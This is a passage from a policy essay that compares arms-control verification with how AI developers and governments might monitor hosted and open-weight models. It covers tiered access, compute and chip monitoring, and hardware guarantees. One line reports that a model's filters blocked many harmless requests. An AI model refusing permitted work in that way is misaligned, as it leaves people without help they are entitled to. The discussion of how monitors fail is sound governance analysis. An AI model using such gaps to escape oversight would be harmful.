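- **Full-Scale Frontier AI:** the most capable models, which vetted organisations could use through a controlled service. Nobody could publish the weights.

An official would look at a model's capability, how independently it can act, the stakes in the field where people will use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. The model would go in the highest tier that any of these factors warrants, so a developer could not get a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it educational. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to certify the tiers. They also want evidence that the safeguards survive attempts to remove them.

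The proposal would turn structured access from one company's choice into a national rule. The rule would bind a competitor who publishes what everyone else withholds, but only if that competitor is in the same country. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Commey points out that American chip controls cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained, and that Chinese rules on AI services give no power over copies abroad. Toh and Jain suggest an international body modelled on the one that publishes Internet standards, but such a body would have no means of enforcement.

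The definition of the top tier would also be hard to maintain. Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably belong in it, judging by the comparison with Mythos 5, and anyone can already download that model. If regulators define the tier by a fixed level of danger, more developers will reach it as training gets cheaper. They could instead define it relative to the best models of the day, but then a developer could eventually publish a model that is as dangerous as ever because others had overtaken it.

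### Monitoring the computers

Once the weights are public, the computers that run the model are the main thing left to monitor. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why this is much harder than monitoring training. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train a leading model, but a user can run it on a cluster of a few. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which governments can find. A private cluster running a downloaded model is more like the undeclared facilities that IAEA inspectors have missed, except that there could be thousands of these clusters.

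A limit on training is also easier to check than a rule against misuse. It can be set as an amount of computation, which an inspector can check without knowing what the model is for. To enforce a rule against misuse, the inspector would have to recognise forbidden work on the chips or make sure that they run only approved models. Both would require looking much more closely at what people do with their own computers.

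In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base a draft treaty on this difference. The United States and China would lead a group of countries that bans training runs above 10^24 calculations and monitors those between 10^22 and 10^24. Governments would track chips from the factory and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. People could keep using existing models.

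That limit would not reliably stop people from running a dangerous open-weight model. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, and 16 H100s with the usual 80 gigabytes each could hold about 1.3 terabytes. Some models are more demanding, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips catch up with the best models within a year. To monitor the use of a particular capability, a government would therefore have to watch more computers each year.

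Barnett and several of the treaty's other drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. This gives them a reason to prefer controls on training, but their technical point does not depend on that goal.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest building the monitor into the hardware. A tamper-proof case would hold the chip and a second processor that checks how the owner uses the chip. A developer could then encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved chips with its safeguards in place. Customers would get a private copy that they couldn't change or pass on. This is close to the halfway point between hosting and publishing that Shevlane thought impossible.

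The design would have to resist tampering by governments, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security. It also has to be in place before a developer releases the weights, because it can't protect a model that people have already downloaded and can run on older chips. Barnett adds that nobody knows how to verify that someone has deleted every copy of a model, so even a government that agreed to give one up could not prove that it had.

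### Preparing for capabilities to spread

If neither the developer nor a government can monitor use, the remaining option is to reduce the harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. This is a case for working on M, because defenders can influence it directly, while L depends on what every other developer publishes.

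In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Claude Mythos in April. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of disaster. Lambert (2026) returned to the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* on 30 October, after a wave of serious software flaws that some people called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by it but was now nervous, and expected an expensive change in how the industry works with software. One reason for optimism was that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploits, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

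The most serious case that month gives the resilience position some support. On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI. TechTarget reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days later attackers had broken into decoy servers, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation. However, PHP is a favourable case for the resilience position, because it has active maintainers and its users had a strong incentive to act quickly. A few weeks without a disaster is also a short test, especially if Sanabria is right that most criminals have not yet needed the new tools.

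The main objection is that people cannot absorb or repair every kind of harm. Patients may die if a hospital has to restrict access for a day, as a news site can. A company can replace a stolen password, but it cannot make stolen medical records private again. Biological harm is even harder to deal with, because an engineered virus could spread around the world before anyone has made a vaccine. Lambert's argument and the evidence from October concern cybersecurity, so they provide almost no basis for judging biological risks.

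The two possible mistakes also differ in how easily a developer can correct them. A developer that withholds weights without good reason can publish them later, although defenders and researchers will have gone without them in the meantime. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Developers therefore have good reason to wait when they are unsure how much harm a model could do, especially when the harm could not be repaired.

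## What the cases share and where they differ

Waiting to release a capability makes most sense if better monitoring could later make the release safer. How much a monitor can achieve varies widely across the four arms control cases and the five AI cases. The table compares all nine cases on the four questions drawn from Paul Nitze's standard.

| Case | Visible trace | Coverage | Detection in time | Response |
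|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test bans | Clear at several kilotons, faint below one | Worldwide | Usually, as a test does no direct military harm | Sanctions, which did not stop North Korea |
| IAEA safeguards | Measurable material | Good at declared sites, reliant on tips elsewhere | Often years, but only days for an advanced enrichment programme | Report to the Security Council, where vetoes apply |
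| New START, while inspections lasted | Launchers visible from space, warheads only up close | Deployed weapons, not stored ones | Years for new launchers, less for added warheads | Withhold data or load more warheads |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Little until people fall ill | No inspectors | Thirteen years to settle the cause at Sverdlovsk | Complaint to the Security Council |
| Hosted models | Requests and answers, but not intent | The provider's own service | Sometimes before the answer, often after the first victims | Block requests, close accounts |
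| Claude Mythos | As above, plus a checked identity | Approved organisations, but not everyone using their access | Missed two weeks of unauthorised use | Withdraw access |
| Stored customer data | Patterns across many requests | Incomplete where customers have zero retention | Slows a patient attacker | Customer often reviews the alert first |
| GPT-6 Astra | Requests, actions and signals inside the model | OpenAI's service, with gaps in some interfaces | Can block an answer before the user sees it | Block, restrict or ban |
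| Open-weight models | None that the developer can see | None on private machines | Usually after harm | Repair and defend |

No monitor does well on all four questions. The treaties are weakest on response, because governments often had good evidence of a violation but no effective way to act on it. Companies that host their models can cut off a user in moments, but they often can't tell whether they should. They can also stop a harmful answer before it reaches the user, which no treaty inspector can do.

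The row for open-weight models looks most like the one for the Biological Weapons Convention. In both cases many people have the means to do harm, and there may be no clear sign of a violation until someone has been harmed.

### Declared and undeclared activity

Monitoring works best on declared items that inspectors can count. Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under comprehensive safeguards, although Iraq's crash programme in 1990 came close. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under such safeguards. Good monitoring at declared sites probably pushed some of the cheating to secret ones.

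Monitoring a hosted AI service is still useful if the alternative is slower or worse. People who want to avoid monitoring can download an open-weight model that is some months behind the best closed ones. Monitoring denies attackers who can run such a model only the extra capability of the closed one. That benefit shrinks as the gap closes, however good the monitoring is.

Seismology is the exception among the treaties, because seismic waves cross borders even if a government has not declared its test site. A private copy of an AI model sends out no such signal. Large data centres are visible, but according to a chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), outside signals alone are unlikely to distinguish authorised from unauthorised use of computing power.

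Even in a hosted service, where Anthropic can limit the number of approved users and the lifetime of an access key, it can't measure a user's honesty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. It finds no comparable method for detecting potential harm from AI systems before it happens.

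### Why monitored parties resist

Arms races are expensive, and inspections could show whether both sides had stopped, yet governments seldom agree to arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections can reveal a country's military weaknesses as well as its cheating. An inspector who searches a military base for banned weapons may learn how to attack it.

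An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating isn't worth trying. It also must not reveal so much useful information that the monitoring side would rather attack or build more weapons than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement "closed" if each side can monitor the other with its own satellites and spies, and "open" if monitoring requires the other side's cooperation. An open agreement is possible only if some level of access meets both requirements.

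Their mathematical model shows how good the monitoring has to be. If we ignore the small discount for delayed gains and losses, a party has no reason to cheat in secret when:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds before the other side can react, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the other side can offer for compliance, G is the gain from succeeding rather than being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, which includes successful attempts because the new weapons soon become known and end the agreement.

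Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the right side is 4, and the monitor needs to detect only a third of the unfinished attempts. If the chance of success is 20%, the right side rises to 9 and the monitor needs to detect 87.5%. A capability that a party can acquire quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 were closed agreements. Large warships took years to build in shipyards that spies could easily observe, so nobody needed inspectors. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed them, but Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were.

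Iraq shows how much damage the conflict between transparency and security can do. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime, which supports Coe and Vaynman's explanation.

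The INF Treaty shows that better design can sometimes solve the problem. After American negotiators gave up on inspections at any time and place, they devised a sensor for a Soviet missile factory. It could show whether a missile leaving the factory was banned, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there.

### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain that the severity of this problem depends on how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

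| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited or no inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies and call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider flawed because of its verification problems. They expect military AI to fall there too, because inspectors would need access to the inner workings of AI systems, and governments would fear exposing everything else that uses the same technology.

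The pattern is convincing for the technologies Vaynman and Volpe studied, but the forecast for AI is less certain because they left out technologies that only support or improve other weapons, and they describe AI as a technology that enables many other capabilities. Their theory is also better at explaining why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors than why governments signed it.

### How well the theories fit AI

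The objections to Anthropic's data rules fit Coe and Vaynman's account well. Customers might accept a check for misuse, but they did not want it to expose legal advice or trade secrets. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is meant to solve this in much the same way as the INF sensor. OpenAI receives the type and severity of suspicious activity but does not see the conversation.

The cases also differ in how much access the monitor starts with. Treaty inspectors can't see inside a state until it lets them in, whereas the provider of a hosted AI service receives every request a customer sends. A customer who asks for zero data retention is therefore asking for more secrecy than it would otherwise have. This puts the provider in a stronger position than any treaty inspector, until a competitor offers the customer better terms.

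Companies also have less to fear from a leak than Saddam did. They could lose money or be sued, while he risked invasion. The conflict should therefore be easier to resolve, and OpenAI and Anthropic both announced alternatives within three months of the original rule, though these may not detect misuse equally well.

Vaynman and Volpe's problem of telling uses apart applies to hacking in a different form. A security test differs from a break-in because the system's owner has given permission. The owner can confirm that permission, but nobody can confirm it by inspecting the model.

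For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of possession, and acknowledge that governments could then respond only after the damage is done. This drawback applies fully to open-weight models, but the provider of a hosted model can act before the damage when its filters recognise a harmful request.

### Rules that fit the monitor, and monitors built later

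The 1963 test ban treaty exempted underground tests, and SALT I limited launchers instead of warheads. In both cases, negotiators restricted what they could monitor, and the weapons programmes continued in the areas they had left out.

Other agreements set limits before anyone could monitor them well enough. The 150-kiloton limit was set in 1974, sixteen years before the parties agreed on on-site measurements. IAEA inspectors got systematic powers to look for undeclared activity only after Iraq had exposed the gap in inspections. Baker cites experts who attribute that gap partly to the original negotiators' assumptions that intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, and that most countries would be unable to produce nuclear fuel entirely on their own.

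Anthropic tried both approaches in 2026. It first made access to its most capable models depend on data storage, then exempted some customers before the replacement system was ready.

Building the monitor later is safer when violations develop slowly. Doubts about the size of Soviet tests could last for years without putting anyone in immediate danger, whereas a user can copy an exploit on the first day of a gap in monitoring.

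Deciding when a monitor is good enough takes judgement as well as technology. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. An AI company makes a similar judgement when it decides how long to store data or how many false alarms to tolerate.

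### Baker's qualified optimism

Baker argues that nuclear experience gives grounds for "qualified optimism" about verifying international agreements on AI. The argument, most of which Baker developed as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, has four steps:

1. The agreement would cover only AI training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips.
2. The chips would contain a verification mechanism, such as a log that shows signs of tampering. Inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners said and that nobody had altered them.
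3. Chip owners would object to the loss of secrecy, the cost and the lack of legal precedent. Nuclear inspectors overcame comparable objections. Almost all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, for example, and the superpowers disclosed their missile bases.
4. Governments would need to prepare by developing affordable checks that protect secrets, and by starting with a limited system that they could easily expand. The IAEA began with research reactors and later covered all declared nuclear facilities.

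Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. The strongest nuclear monitoring systems also have an encouraging record, although few states are known to have tested them by committing serious violations.

The weak point in Baker's argument is that it takes the objections one at a time and asks whether some nuclear agreement overcame a similar one. Daley argues that in AI the problems make each other worse. Fear of spying limits what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents then demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying.

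Better technology could ease this circular problem. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, expects new tools to make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Daley is more cautious, because even narrow reports can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and future AI systems may infer more from the stored data. Nobody has yet shown that such checks can withstand a hostile state, so Baker's conclusion depends on research that may not succeed.

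The more important limit for release decisions is that Baker's case concerns training, while misuse happens when people use a finished model. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, chip monitors would start by distinguishing the training of new models from the running of existing ones, and people could keep using current AI. An inspector could therefore approve a data centre where someone was using an existing model to plan an attack.

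*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to rules on large-scale deployment. One method it examined is repeating part of a chip's workload, which could help show whether an operator had described a computation truthfully, but not whether a customer had permission to test a bank's computers.

Domestic law can address some of the remaining problems. Koonin (2026) considers it broadly feasible to regulate domestic uses of AI but much harder to control development worldwide. Domestic regulation does seem feasible for a hospital or bank that openly offers an AI service, since it resembles a declared site, but it helps less against a criminal with a private copy of a model. According to the Perry World House chapter, ensuring compliance is infeasible across the mass of smaller AI systems and uses but possible for the most advanced systems.

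### Users, speed and the company's interests

A treaty inspector knows who the possible violators are. New START had two parties, and the IAEA applies safeguards in about 190 states. A large AI service may have hundreds of millions of users, and one person can open several accounts or steal someone else's.

This also weakens deterrence. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement without security risks is always worth enough to deter cheating if the monitoring is good enough, because arms races and wars are so much worse. An anonymous account, however, may be worth very little to its user. In the earlier example, cheating had an expected gain of 4. If an attacker would lose only an account worth 2, even certain detection would not deter the attempt. The provider has to block the misuse or give users more to lose. Vetting can give them more to lose, because a security professional who misuses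 a model risks a career.

The cases also differ in how much time monitors have. Treaty monitors often have years to investigate, while an AI provider may have to rely on software that detects the danger at once. Training a large model is a slower process, but Daley warns that detecting a forbidden training run after someone has copied the finished model provides "information, not a warning".

An AI company sells the access it monitors, so it loses revenue when it suspends a customer or delays a release. New START's inspectors worked for a rival government, which had good reason to look hard for violations. An AI company also has a reason to be strict, since crimes committed with its model can damage its reputation. Claude Fable 5's filters, for example, were strict enough to block many harmless requests. But outsiders can't easily tell which interest prevailed in a particular decision.

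Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, say the leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can design regulations. An independent monitor could reduce the conflict of interest by inspecting confidential records and publishing only whether the company had followed its rules. Coe and Vaynman suggest such an arrangement for states, but warn that both sides have to trust that the monitor is impartial and can keep secrets. Iraq had good reason to doubt that its monitors could keep secrets.

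### Testing the strict rule

The strict rule is easiest to justify when a developer is considering whether to publish a model that could help someone create a pandemic virus, since nobody could recall the model and the harm might be irreversible. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that an arms control agreement is "only as strong as its ability to verify compliance". Governments relied on a promise instead when they banned biological weapons, and the Soviet Union secretly continued its programme.

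Project Glasswing is the hardest case for the rule. Anthropic could not reliably verify who was using Claude Mythos Preview, so the strict rule would have kept the model from everyone. Defenders would have lost their head start, and open-weight models with similar hacking abilities would still have appeared within months.

The rule also needs a reliable way to decide which models it covers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A developer could follow the strict rule in good faith and still release a dangerous model if its tests missed a dangerous capability.

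### Testing the proportional rule

Arms control offers some support for the proportional rule. Inspectors gained access to research reactors before other nuclear facilities, and to medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Each step gave governments experience that made the next one easier to accept. Similarly, an AI company can start with users it knows and learn how its monitoring fails before admitting more.

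The proportional rule works less well when monitoring deteriorates or falls behind, as happened under New START and when Anthropic exempted some customers from data storage. The rule does little more than describe a company's decisions if the company can lower its standard whenever the standard becomes expensive to meet.

A fixed measure would help, especially if someone other than the company applied it. The Perry World House chapter suggests requiring that extracting a dangerous capability from a model cost more than creating it by other means. A developer whose safeguards fell below that standard would have to give notice before release. The standard would loosen as open-weight models improved, which is reasonable because the restriction would then achieve less. But it would not stop a vetted user who already had the capability from misusing it.

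### Testing the resilience rule

The resilience rule is strongest once a capable open-weight model is public. Closing accounts or storing conversations has no effect on private copies of the model. Repairing a flaw protects people whichever model an attacker uses, even if no monitor has identified the attacker.

The hardest counterexample comes from cybersecurity, where repair should work best. Even with a head start, some open-source maintainers struggled to keep up with the flaws Anthropic reported during Project Glasswing. If Anthropic had published the model in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while maintainers were still working through the reports.

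In biology, there may be no way to make a repair in time. The Perry World House chapter predicts a period in which only the most capable models greatly help malicious users. It suggests extending that period through safeguards and limits on open-weight releases, so that society has longer to prepare. A rule that relies on defences alone would lose the extra time that access controls provide for strengthening those defences.
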